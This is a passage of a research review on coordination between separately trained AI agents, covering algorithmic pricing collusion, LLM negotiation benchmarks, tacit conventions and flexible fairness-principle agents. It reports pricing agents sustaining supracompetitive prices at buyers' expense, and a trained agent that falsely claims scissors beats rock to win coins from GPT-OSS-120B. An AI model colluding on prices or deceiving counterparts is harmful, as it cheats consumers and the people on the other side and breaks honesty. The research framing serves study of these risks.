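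The LOLA agents that cooperated with strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma had only one way to cooperate, but two pricing agents need compatible responses to hundreds of possible price combinations.

### The same price with a different way back

Calvano and colleagues diagrammed the behaviour of one trained pair. Each point stands for the two prices in one round, and an arrow leads from it to the prices the pair will charge next. From every point, the arrows lead back to the pair's usual prices, in six rounds on average. Pairs trained in other runs settled on different prices and also responded differently to prices outside their usual pattern. Two pairs could therefore settle on the same price but return to it through different sequences of prices after a disturbance.

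A small invented example shows why that matters. Suppose there are only three prices, and the sellers from runs A and B follow these rules:

| Prices in the last round | Run A's sellers charge | Run B's sellers charge |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Both medium | Low | High |
| Both low | High | Medium |
| Anything else | Low | Medium |

Two sellers from the same run return to the high price within two rounds of any disturbance. When a seller from run A faces one from run B, they stay at the high price if they start there. From any of the other eight price combinations, they settle permanently into one charging the low price and the other the medium price, because each keeps repeating the move that would have led its own training partner back to the high price.

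The two runs agree on the outcome but not on how to enforce or restore it. This mismatch is harder to spot than one between a run that settles on 6 and 4 and a run that settles on 4 and 6, because both runs earn the same payoffs in self-play. It also seems to matter a great deal. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired strangers whose runs had reached the same price, the index was 0.14, almost exactly the same as for strangers in general. However, they averaged over all 225 starting points, so two such sellers might still keep a shared high price if they started there and nothing disturbed them.

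Researchers disagree about whether the price drops that follow undercutting are punishment. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut for a round, its rival cut prices too, and then both returned to the old level. They concluded that the sellers sustained high prices by punishing anyone who undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern, and confirmed that undercutting for one round lost money in 92% of pairs. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*. And a seller that responded as well as possible to its partner's frozen policy would have earned 17.5% more on average. On this account, prices stay high because neither seller tries the deviations that would raise its profit.

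Sellers from different runs have learned different ways to return to high prices. This can explain the failed pairings without relying on punishment, as was also the case with the LOLA agents.

### Learning again after deployment

Collusion can return if the sellers keep learning. Calvano and colleagues' re-matched sellers settled in less than a tenth of their original training time, at a somewhat lower index than before. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the time earlier studies needed at roughly 40,000 rounds. For sellers that change prices every 15 minutes, that is about 14 months of reduced profits. Two companies that negotiate a supply contract once a year could not wait for anything close to that many rounds.

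Learning with one new partner also does little to prepare a seller for the next. In a workshop version of *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum and Zahn found that further learning restored collusion only in the current environment, even after sellers had learned in several environments one after another. Better algorithms may shorten this learning. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), agents with neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning agents in some runs.

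Besides speed, another obstacle is that each company may prefer that the other's agent do the adapting. Luo and colleagues gave separately trained sellers 10,000 rounds together and let each company choose its seller's starting policy and learning rate. When both sellers had the same costs, in one equilibrium both started with a collusive policy and learned fast, which brought the index back to about 0.7. When one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, most of the collusion disappeared. The low-cost company then did best with a seller that priced competitively and hardly learned. A company can lose by deploying the more flexible agent, as in Bach or Stravinsky.

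### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion also survived a change of partner when each seller could observe only its own last price. They attributed the original failure to policies overfitting to one rival's habits. A seller that cannot observe its rival cannot learn those habits, and once learning stops, its prices follow a fixed sequence whoever the rival is.

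They are also easy to exploit. If one always charges 1.92, a rival that charges 1.66 earns 0.41 per round and leaves it with 0.20, less than it would earn under competition. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) found a similar weakness in sellers that instead estimate demand from past sales. Sellers that used rivals' prices earned more than those that ignored them, so each had an incentive to use them, and when all of them did, prices became competitive.

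This remedy would not work in the demand game either. Two sellers that ignore each other still make some sales whatever prices they set, but two agents that each insist on 6 of the 10 units get nothing.

### Rivals with different algorithms

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) defends self-play training by arguing that it produces strategies that work well against many opponents. This argument is reasonable for two-player games in which the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, such as the France-versus-Austria version of Diplomacy. The tests that pair separately trained algorithms suggest that it does not hold for pricing, even when only the random seed differs between training runs.

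Some recent studies vary the settings of the learning algorithm. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, simulated a million combinations of settings for two Q-learning sellers. When each seller's designer chose the best settings against the other's choice, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Prices were much higher only when the designers chose their settings jointly. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that sellers with different settings rarely all earned more than competitive profits. They also found that agents could overcome this problem if they learned to model their rivals.

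In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) paired sellers that differed in more basic ways. Most of the sellers used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open language model from early 2025, and each pair played up to 1,000 rounds.

| Pairing | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language-model sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
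| One that observes its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| Larger and smaller language models | 21% |

The pairs that included a Q-learner never reached stable collusion. The language model tried to hold its price steady, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own price in response.

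Two identical language models, by contrast, needed only 195 rounds on average to settle on a high price, far fewer than re-matched Q-learners. They had not trained together on this market, but as copies of one model they may have started with similar pricing tendencies. The larger and smaller models needed 458 rounds, and the larger one tended to set a price that the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also reports that price leadership occurs in markets that mix different language models, and that some models are more inclined to collude than others. Differences between agents therefore do not always prevent agreement, and may help if they make it clear which agent should lead.

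### An agreement at the buyers' expense

The sellers have a surplus to share, and repeated play gives them many equilibria to choose from. But nobody trained them on rival principles of fairness, and when their costs are equal, charging the same price gives them equal profits, which leaves little conflict over how to split the surplus. Most of the failure in these experiments is therefore a failure to coordinate, though the sellers also have an incentive to undercut each other.

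When sellers have unequal costs, they have to settle who should sell more as well as how high prices should be, which makes the problem more like bargaining. Calvano and colleagues note that the highest total profit requires the low-cost seller to expand at the other's expense, which can leave the high-cost seller worse off than under competition. That outcome satisfies a utilitarian rule but not an egalitarian one. Sellers that trained together found a compromise nobody had specified. When one had half the other's costs, they still reached an index of 0.76, and a disproportionate part of the gain went to the high-cost seller. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that separately trained sellers would have much more trouble compromising.

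Unlike a failed deal between the two companies in the earlier examples, a failure to collude benefits buyers, and they gain more than the sellers forgo. If both sellers in the market above move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, together they gain about 0.23 a round, while consumer surplus (the value buyers get from a purchase beyond what they pay) falls by about 0.39.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes evidence from real markets in Germany that petrol stations' margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations after both had adopted pricing software. It also notes that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices, so the software behind such increases may work quite differently from the agents in these experiments.

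Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different algorithms, while Eschenbaum and colleagues advise regulators to focus on firms that coordinate how they design their algorithms. According to Grondin and colleagues, a brief from the US Federal Trade Commission implies that existing law covers rivals that agree on settings or share a trained pricing algorithm. But in a negotiation that affects nobody else, such an agreement could be a sensible way for two companies to avoid deadlock.

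## Negotiation between agents built on different language models

In the pricing experiments, copies of one language model agreed on a high price without having trained together. A language model has habits before it plays any particular game because its developer trains it on a vast amount of human text. Developers use much of the same text, so models from different companies might share enough habits to reach deals without joint training. In most tests so far, they reach deals when they can exchange offers or messages, but when they cannot, even copies of one model often fail to coordinate.

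### Deal or No Deal

Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced the game Deal or No Deal in 2017, and it became a common test for bargaining agents. Two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but each knows only its own values for the individual items. The players discuss a division, then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists together exactly match the pool, each player scores the value of its items. Otherwise both score zero. This rule is stricter than the one in the Nash demand game, where players can also reach a deal if their demands add up to less than the whole.

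Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on this game. In each round of training, two copies played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model further on the dialogues that scored above average. They did this for up to ten rounds and also had people play against the model. In a second version of the game, both players received the sum of the two scores. (The scores after training are the best the model reached.)

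| | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points: average score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Own points: games with a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Summed points: average score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Summed points: games with a deal | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Scores with people rose to about 6 times the original level in the first version and 2.5 times in the second, which suggests that much of what the model learned with copies of itself was also useful with people. It still reached fewer deals with people than with copies. Some of that gap was human error, since people did not always finish reading the model's long messages. The rest may come from habits that only a copy would share. Games between models from separate training runs could separate these causes, which games with people cannot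 do.

The model mainly learned to finish the game. When games with people ended in a deal, scores did not rise with further training. The trained model made fewer invalid proposals and invented fewer items, which helps with any partner. Liao and colleagues also suggested that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, and that a model trained on many people's writing may resemble a population of different partners.

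In a third version, each player's score was its own points minus the other player's. The model learned to reach deals with copies of itself but did not improve against GPT-4. As in two-player Diplomacy, an exact equilibrium strategy would also have worked against an unfamiliar opponent, so the training probably did not reach one.

In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) used a version without conversation, in which the players take turns proposing a split. They trained five agents without any human data and had 129 people play 547 games against them. Of these games, 96.2% ended in a deal, compared with 99.8% of games between two people. Taking turns probably helped, since a player whose first proposal fails can make another.

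The agent trained by ordinary self-play did better with people than with a copy of itself. The product of the two players' average scores, which the Nash solution maximises, was 38.1 with people and 23.5 with a copy. For the most cooperative agent, the product was lower with people (41.4) than with a copy (44.5), perhaps because, as Li and colleagues suggested, the agent had overfitted to conventions that agents had learned among themselves.

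### Mixed pairs that outperformed copies

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* compared pairs of agents built on the same language model with pairs built on different ones. The two agents buy from a shared supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has a budget and three private projects. A project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents send each other up to five messages, then buy at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the supply, neither earns anything in that round. A game lasts four rounds.

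The researchers varied the conflict between the agents, which they measured as the ratio of the best joint reward to the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the supply to itself. At a ratio of 1, both agents can carry out their best plans. At 0.5, they must give up half of that sum between them. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone on its first attempt with all the information, so any failure came from the interaction.

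The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and each pair played 40 games at each level of conflict. The table gives the share of the best joint reward that each pair achieved. The last column gives, for a ratio of 0.5, the share of rounds in which the agents asked for too much.

| Pair | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1 | Clashes at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with a copy | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% | 22.7% |
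| Sonnet 4.5 with a copy | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 with a copy | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% | 38.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% | 29.4% |

When goals conflicted most, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8% together, well above what either achieved with a copy of itself. Some other mixed pairs, such as GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 at a ratio of 0.8, scored lower than the stronger model did with its copy. A strong model will usually do worse with a weak partner, however familiar the two are, so a fairer benchmark is the average of the two models' results with copies. All nine mixed results beat that average, by 1.5 to 14 points.

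The mixed pairs' advantage came from clashing less, not from finding better plans. At a ratio of 0.5, they clashed in about 19% of rounds, compared with 30% for the same-model pairs. They reached the best possible allocation in 29% of rounds on average, compared with 33% for the same-model pairs.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* suggests that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. Two copies of the same model may both insist or both give way, while with two different models, one may lead and the other follow, as some pricing agents did. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of its partners' explicit proposals, Qwen 3.5 accepted 32% and GPT-5 mini accepted 21%, so the best mixed pair combined the most and the least accommodating models. However, acceptance rates can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3.5's rate is about as far from Sonnet 4.5's as from GPT-5 mini's, and it gained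 far less from being paired with Sonnet 4.5.

### Why a copy is not a training partner

These results show that cross-play is not always worse than self-play. They do not contradict the earlier experiments, because "self-play" means something different here. Two copies of a language model start with the same habits, but unlike reinforcement learning agents that trained together, they have usually not adjusted to each other in the game. Identical habits help when both players need to make the same choice, but can hurt when one player needs to take less so that the other can take more.

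Identical training was also a poor substitute for conversation. When same-model pairs could not send messages, they achieved only 18.0% of the best joint reward at a ratio of 0.5, and clashed in almost four rounds out of five. (They also knew nothing about each other's projects, so this was not a pure test of shared conventions.)

Conversation led some agents to agree on a plan and then not follow it. A language model that reviewed the transcripts identified this failure in 41.7% of the rounds that ended in a clash. Some agents planned their purchases again without referring to the split they had just proposed. Letting GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 see each other's projects reduced clashes but hardly reduced the number of broken agreements. Separately trained agents with incompatible conventions fail for a different reason, which is that they never had a common plan, so a remedy for one problem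 may not help with the other.

Mixed pairs don't always do better than pairs of copies. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with copies of themselves and with one another. Every mixed pair that included one small model with 8 billion parameters ended in mutual defection, because the small model defected and its partner then did the same.

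### Similar rates of agreement, different divisions

Models can reach deals reliably and still differ in how they divide the gains. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer that knew the likely demand for a product and a seller that did not took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. They reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations.

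When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI sellers therefore averaged about 60%. If an OpenAI seller and a Qwen buyer each demanded their average share at the same time, as in the Nash demand game, the demands would add up to 130% and both would get nothing. In a negotiation with repeated offers, either can lower its demand.

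Which agent concedes matters to the people the agents represent. When flagship models from different providers negotiated, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen's flagship kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to another provider's model. *PieArena* (2026), a set of realistic negotiation scenarios, tests every pair of models with the roles assigned both ways. It also lets each model speak first in half of the games and gives both sides a fallback payoff if they reach no deal.

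Disagreement can cause losses through delay. Negotiations in Liang and Xu's study lasted 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the available surplus, depending on how impatient the parties were. A high agreement rate can reflect poor judgement. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagship models never did.

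Among newer models, sellers seem to do about equally well whether the buyer is the same model or a different one. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 as a seller against itself and 0.513 against another model. A model called Terra scored 0.503 and 0.504. These scores are only for sellers, so they do not show whether the buyers did equally well.

### Reinforcement learning on top of a language model

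Further training could weaken language models' shared habits. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families to maximise their own rewards in games that tempt players to be greedy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than greedy agents, then drifted towards defection.

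The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues had used for negotiations with proportional shares. One of the new games, Trust-and-Split, uses the same sharing rule but lets the players exchange messages. In each round, two players divide 10 coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Two greedy players split the coins evenly and average 27.5 points each. Players who always let the winning hand take all the coins average 50. The trained agents averaged 41.6 with their training partners.

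Piche and colleagues trained with eight random seeds, but whenever they tested two learned agents together, both came from the same seed. These tests can show whether a training method tends to produce cooperative pairs and how well its agents resist greedy ones, but not whether cooperative agents from different seeds would work together.

In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which would lower the cross-play average even if no conventions clashed. Of the 28 possible cross-play pairs, 12 would combine a cooperative agent with a greedy one. Against agents that had learned to be greedy, the trained agents averaged 26.2 points and their partners 30.0. If mixed pairs scored equally low and all cooperative agents were fully compatible, the average would drop from about 42 in self-play to about 38 in cross-play. A researcher could easily mistake a drop of that size for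 evidence of incompatible conventions.

Even a full matrix for this game would reveal little about bargaining, because the rules always produce a deal, as they do in Duque and colleagues' game. Each player can also expect the winning hand half the time, so giving all the coins to the player who holds it maximises the total and treats both players equally over many rounds. The agents therefore have no conflict between principles of fairness to resolve.

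The study shows one danger of agreeing easily. The researchers trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The agent learned to claim falsely that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. Counting deals would miss this failure, because the victim still agrees to a deal but gets fewer coins.

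### Conventions from shared text

Without messages, agents have to rely on what they already have in common. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the Nash demand game and battle of the sexes (also called Bach or Stravinsky). When different models played the Nash demand game, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the good. These averages suggest that the models were more likely to leave part of the good unclaimed than to demand more than the whole between them. But the two players in this game are in identical positions, so the result is little evidence about games where several divisions are defensible.

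Cooperation rates varied far more across models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, than success in coordination games, which ranged from 62% to 85%. Affonso attributed the similarities between models to shared training text and the differences to each developer's later training. This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because it varied neither kind of training.

The coordination figure also combines Bach or Stravinsky with different games, including one where one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match, so it does not show whether models from different developers favour different concerts. Only 16 of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another.

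The Bargaining Table is a closer test of unspoken agreement under conflict. Two players sit at different places on a 9-by-9 board with several disks, and each player assigns every disk to either themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Every complete set of matching assignments is an equilibrium, so five disks give 32 equilibria, which the players rank differently. The board's layout suggests the convention of giving each disk to the nearer player.

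*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of two open OpenAI models with recorded choices by students. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, averaged 28.5 points while the students averaged 32.0. With the smaller GPT-oss-20B, the model's average was also 28.5, but the students' fell to 18.8. The larger model's results resembled those of a simple program that always gives a disk to the nearer player. The model may have learned this convention from human text or worked it out from the board. Because the partners were people, the result does not show that two different models would agree.

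In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in a randomly shuffled list. Similarly, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* found a game in which the outcome depended on the players' seats rather than which models occupied them, but the favoured option, Opera, was also listed first. Picking the first option works as a convention if both agents see the same list, but two companies that write their own instructions may well list the options in different orders.

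Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that shared text can supply several competing conventions. In their simplest game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but the rules don't define what the light means. A correct guess earns both players 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. For strangers, this is the safe choice, like the lever worth 0.9.

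Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. This failed in one game with GPT-5.2, which decided that the natural meaning was "dog". Both models treated an arbitrary convention as obvious. The players' interests were identical, so fairness had nothing to do with the failure.

The researchers also asked models to write programs that played both roles, and treated each program as equivalent to a training run. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Programs did clearly worse when paired with other programs than when playing both roles themselves, even when the same model had written both. Pairing different programs is the closest language-model equivalent of cross-play between seeds. Self-play regains its advantage here because the two halves of one program follow the same convention.

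Many programs used alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog", but they differed in how they ordered "on" and "off". Some treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" came first and meant "cat". The order of the animals can also change with the language, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

In another game, one option had a slightly higher payoff and another had a large red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the option with the arrow in all six of its runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would work if everyone used it, and both are easy to find in human writing.

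Newer models have not consistently solved the problem. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often in the cat-and-dog game, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Knowing that its partner is a copy can even make a model do worse. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical model, the share of games in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the other games, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not tell from the light which animal it had seen.

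## Agents that can switch between fairness principles

Agents trained on different principles never chose the same concert in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, because each could follow only its own principle. Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that can switch principles during play, and called the agents' policies norm-adaptive.

A norm here consists of the policies that comply with it, a rule for judging whether the other player has departed from it, and the policies that punish a departure. A norm-adaptive policy has at least two norms, uses the history of play to select one, and then acts as that norm prescribes. For each norm, some possible history must lead the policy to select it. The tit-for-tat agent amTFT(w) is not norm-adaptive, because the two responses it switches between, cooperating and punishing, belong to the same norm.

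### How amTFT(W) works

The flexible version of the algorithm, amTFT(W), takes a set W of welfare functions instead of a single function w.

1. The agent starts by following one function from W, chosen at random or in order of preference.
2. If the other player does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether that player is simply following a different welfare function. If so, the agent draws a function from W again and does not punish.
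3. If the other player is really defecting, the agent punishes it, as amTFT(w) would.

Suppose the row agent has both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse function in its set, while the column agent has only the inequity-averse one. The row agent starts with the utilitarian function and goes to Bach, while its partner goes to Stravinsky. An inequity-averse partner would go to Stravinsky, so the row agent draws again from its set. It has an even chance of drawing the inequity-averse function, and once it does, the two agents meet at Stravinsky from then on.

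If the agent picks one of the two principles at random, with equal chances, at the start and after every clash, it will clash once on average before the first match, or in 5% of a 20-round game. The average is the same when both agents are flexible, provided they draw at random. If each switched to its other principle after every clash, they would swap concerts every round and never meet.

Stastny and colleagues tried various combinations of welfare-function sets in the repeated concert game. The agents came close to the best attainable payoffs, and failures remained only when the two sets shared no welfare function.

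Agreement depends on whether the agents' behaviour is compatible, though overlap between the sets is a good guide in that experiment. An agent that knows only the Nash solution and one that knows only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution have no function in common, yet both solutions prescribe attending each concert half the time. Two agents that share the Nash solution can still clash in every round if they alternate out of step, and choosing a new principle would not fix this.

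Flexibility also helped in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. The table gives the NormalizedScore for each pairing, including the four inflexible pairings described earlier.

| First agent's set | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

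Every pairing with at least one flexible agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95. The pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the first agent became flexible, but only to 0.69 when the second one did. A likely explanation is that an inflexible utilitarian agent still punishes its partner for trying out the inequity-averse principle.

Flexibility sometimes lowered the score. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, while a utilitarian agent paired with a flexible one scored 0.69, even though the flexible agent could have followed the utilitarian principle throughout. Searching for a shared principle can waste time when the agents would have agreed anyway. The published table has no standard errors, so the smaller differences may be noise.

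The method can recognise only the principles its designer included. A partner that follows an unlisted principle may look like a defector. Adding more principles reduces that risk, but it also gives a selfish partner more ways to pass off its behaviour as principled.

### Announcing principles before play

If agents can exchange messages, they can look for a shared principle before the game begins. Stastny and colleagues described a simple protocol for doing so in their March 2021 draft. Each company trains one policy for every welfare function it is willing to accept, and the agents then announce which functions those are. If they have any in common, the protocol picks one of the shared functions uniformly at random, and both agents follow it. Otherwise, each agent uses a default policy, which is utilitarian for the row player and inequity-averse for the column player.

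Applied to the concert game, the protocol gives these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| Row player announces | Column player: utilitarian | Column player: inequity-averse | Column player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Inequity-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players announce both functions, they always reach an agreement, with expected payoffs of 3 for the row player and 1.5 for the column player. But this is not an equilibrium, because the row player can raise its payoff to 4 by announcing only the utilitarian function, and the column player can raise its payoff to 2 by announcing only the inequity-averse one.

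Four pairs of announcements are equilibria. Two lead to Bach, one where both players announce only the utilitarian function and one where the row player announces only that function and the column player announces both functions. The other two lead to Stravinsky, one where both players announce only the inequity-averse function and one where the column player announces only that function and the row player announces both.

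Neither player has a good reason to announce only the function that favours the other player. Announcing both is never worse for it and is sometimes better. The real choice is therefore between insisting on one's preferred function and being flexible:

| | Column player insists | Column player is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Row player insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row player is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

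This has the same structure as Chicken. The two companies first disagreed over which concert their agents should attend, and now they disagree in a similar way over which agent should be flexible. If one company can prove that its agent accepts only one principle, the other company's best option is to deploy a flexible agent, much as the seller had to concede to Schelling's committed buyer.

In another equilibrium, each company chooses at random, insisting with probability 1/3. The agents then fail to agree in one game out of nine, and the companies' expected payoffs are about 2.67 and 1.33. Both would do better if both were always flexible, but neither can rely on the other to stay flexible.

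Stastny and colleagues state in the final paper that replacing a one-principle agent with a flexible agent that also accepts that principle makes neither player worse off. In the announcement game, this holds only if the partner accepts a single principle. If the partner is flexible, the replacement lowers the row player's payoff from 4 to 3.

The protocol chooses at random, and the players may disagree about the odds. The row player would like the utilitarian function to come up more than half the time, and the column player would like it to come up less than half the time, so they have another bargaining problem.

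A random choice between two efficient outcomes can also be inefficient. Suppose the possible agreements are worth (10, 2), (8, 3.5) and (4, 4) to the two players. The utilitarian function selects the first and the egalitarian function selects the last. Tossing a coin between them gives an average of (7, 3), but both players would prefer (8, 3.5). This does not happen in the concert game, where the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line.

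In a pure coordination game, by contrast, announcing every option is at least as good as any other announcement, whatever the partner does.

### The limit on payoffs between insistent agents

Stastny and colleagues argue that the tension between flexibility and exploitation is not specific to their algorithm. Their argument starts from the definition of an equilibrium.

Let (b₁, b₂) be an equilibrium pair of policies that leads to Bach, with payoffs of (4, 1), and let (s₁, s₂) be one that leads to Stravinsky, with payoffs of (2, 2). Suppose each company deploys its policy from the equilibrium it prefers, so b₁ meets s₂.

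In the Stravinsky equilibrium, player 1 cannot gain by switching from s₁ to b₁. In the Bach equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by switching from b₂ to s₂. Therefore:

V₁(b₁, s₂) ≤ V₁(s₁, s₂) = 2

V₂(b₁, s₂) ≤ V₂(b₁, b₂) = 1

Each player gets at most the lower of its two agreement payoffs, so the pair can do no better than (2, 1). To reach that limit, the agents would have to attend Bach together in a third of the rounds, attend Stravinsky together in another third, and clash in the rest. The limit would apply even if the agents could exchange reliable messages during the game, as long as each pair of policies was still in equilibrium.

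The paper by Stastny and colleagues states this limit without requiring that each player insist on the principle it prefers, but the argument needs that condition. If each company instead deploys the policy from the equilibrium that the *other* prefers, s₁ meets b₂, and the same reasoning gives:

V₁(s₁, b₂) ≤ V₁(b₁, b₂) = 4

V₂(s₁, b₂) ≤ V₂(s₁, s₂) = 2

These are each player's higher agreement payoffs, so they do not rule out an efficient deal. The announcement game is a counterexample to the broader claim. It has one equilibrium in which the row player insists and the column player is flexible, with payoffs (4, 1), and another in which the column player insists and the row player is flexible, with payoffs (2, 2). Pairing the flexible players from these two equilibria gives (3, 1.5), which is better for both than (2, 1).

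An agent cannot be both fully robust and impossible to exploit. Suppose the row player's company wants an agent that reaches (4, 1) with a utilitarian partner but also accepts (2, 2) from an inequity-averse one. The column player's company can then raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by deploying an inequity-averse agent. The row player's agent is robust because it reaches an efficient deal with either partner, but it is exploitable because the other company can choose the deal through the agent it deploys. To remove this incentive, the row player's agent would have to hold an inequity-averse partner to a payoff of 1 or less, which would waste some of the surplus.

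The limit is only a maximum. The agents trained on different principles got (0, 0), well below (2, 1).

### Giving way without rewarding stubbornness

An agent can give way partly instead of fully. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises a proposal by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for cooperating with agents that have different ideas of fairness while resisting exploitation. In this version, each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which, by its own standard, it is not exploited.

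Under a similar simple rule, an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other player gets no more than the agent considers fair. In the concert game, the column agent thinks (2, 2) is fair, so it will accept a payoff below 2 as long as the row player gets no more than 2. The row agent thinks (4, 1) is fair, so it will accept a payoff below 4 as long as the column player gets no more than 1. The best outcome that satisfies both conditions is (2, 1), which is the limit derived above.

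This is much better than (0, 0), and neither player gains by insisting. The row player gets 2 whether it insists or accepts Stravinsky, and the column player gets 1 whether it insists or accepts Bach. To give agents a positive reason to accept the other's principle, a designer would have to make them waste slightly more when they disagreed. The agents would also need some way to coordinate, such as a fixed cycle of one round at Bach, one at Stravinsky and one in which they choose differently.

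Stastny and colleagues also suggest making the agent more likely to draw some principles from its set than others. It could favour the principles it prefers or those its partner is more likely to follow.

The effect of favouring one's own principle is easy to calculate if both agents draw again after every clash. Let x and y be the probabilities that the row agent and the column agent draw Bach. They match each round with probability m = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) and clash an average of (1 − m)/m times before their first match.

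| Row agent draws Bach | Column agent draws Bach | Average clashes before a match | Chance of settling on Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | They never match | None |

A biased row agent gets its favourite concert 90% of the time against an even-handed partner, without any extra clashes. If both agents are equally biased, neither gains an advantage and they lose over a fifth of a 20-round game. Each company is tempted to make its agent slightly less flexible, just as each was tempted to shorten its announcement.

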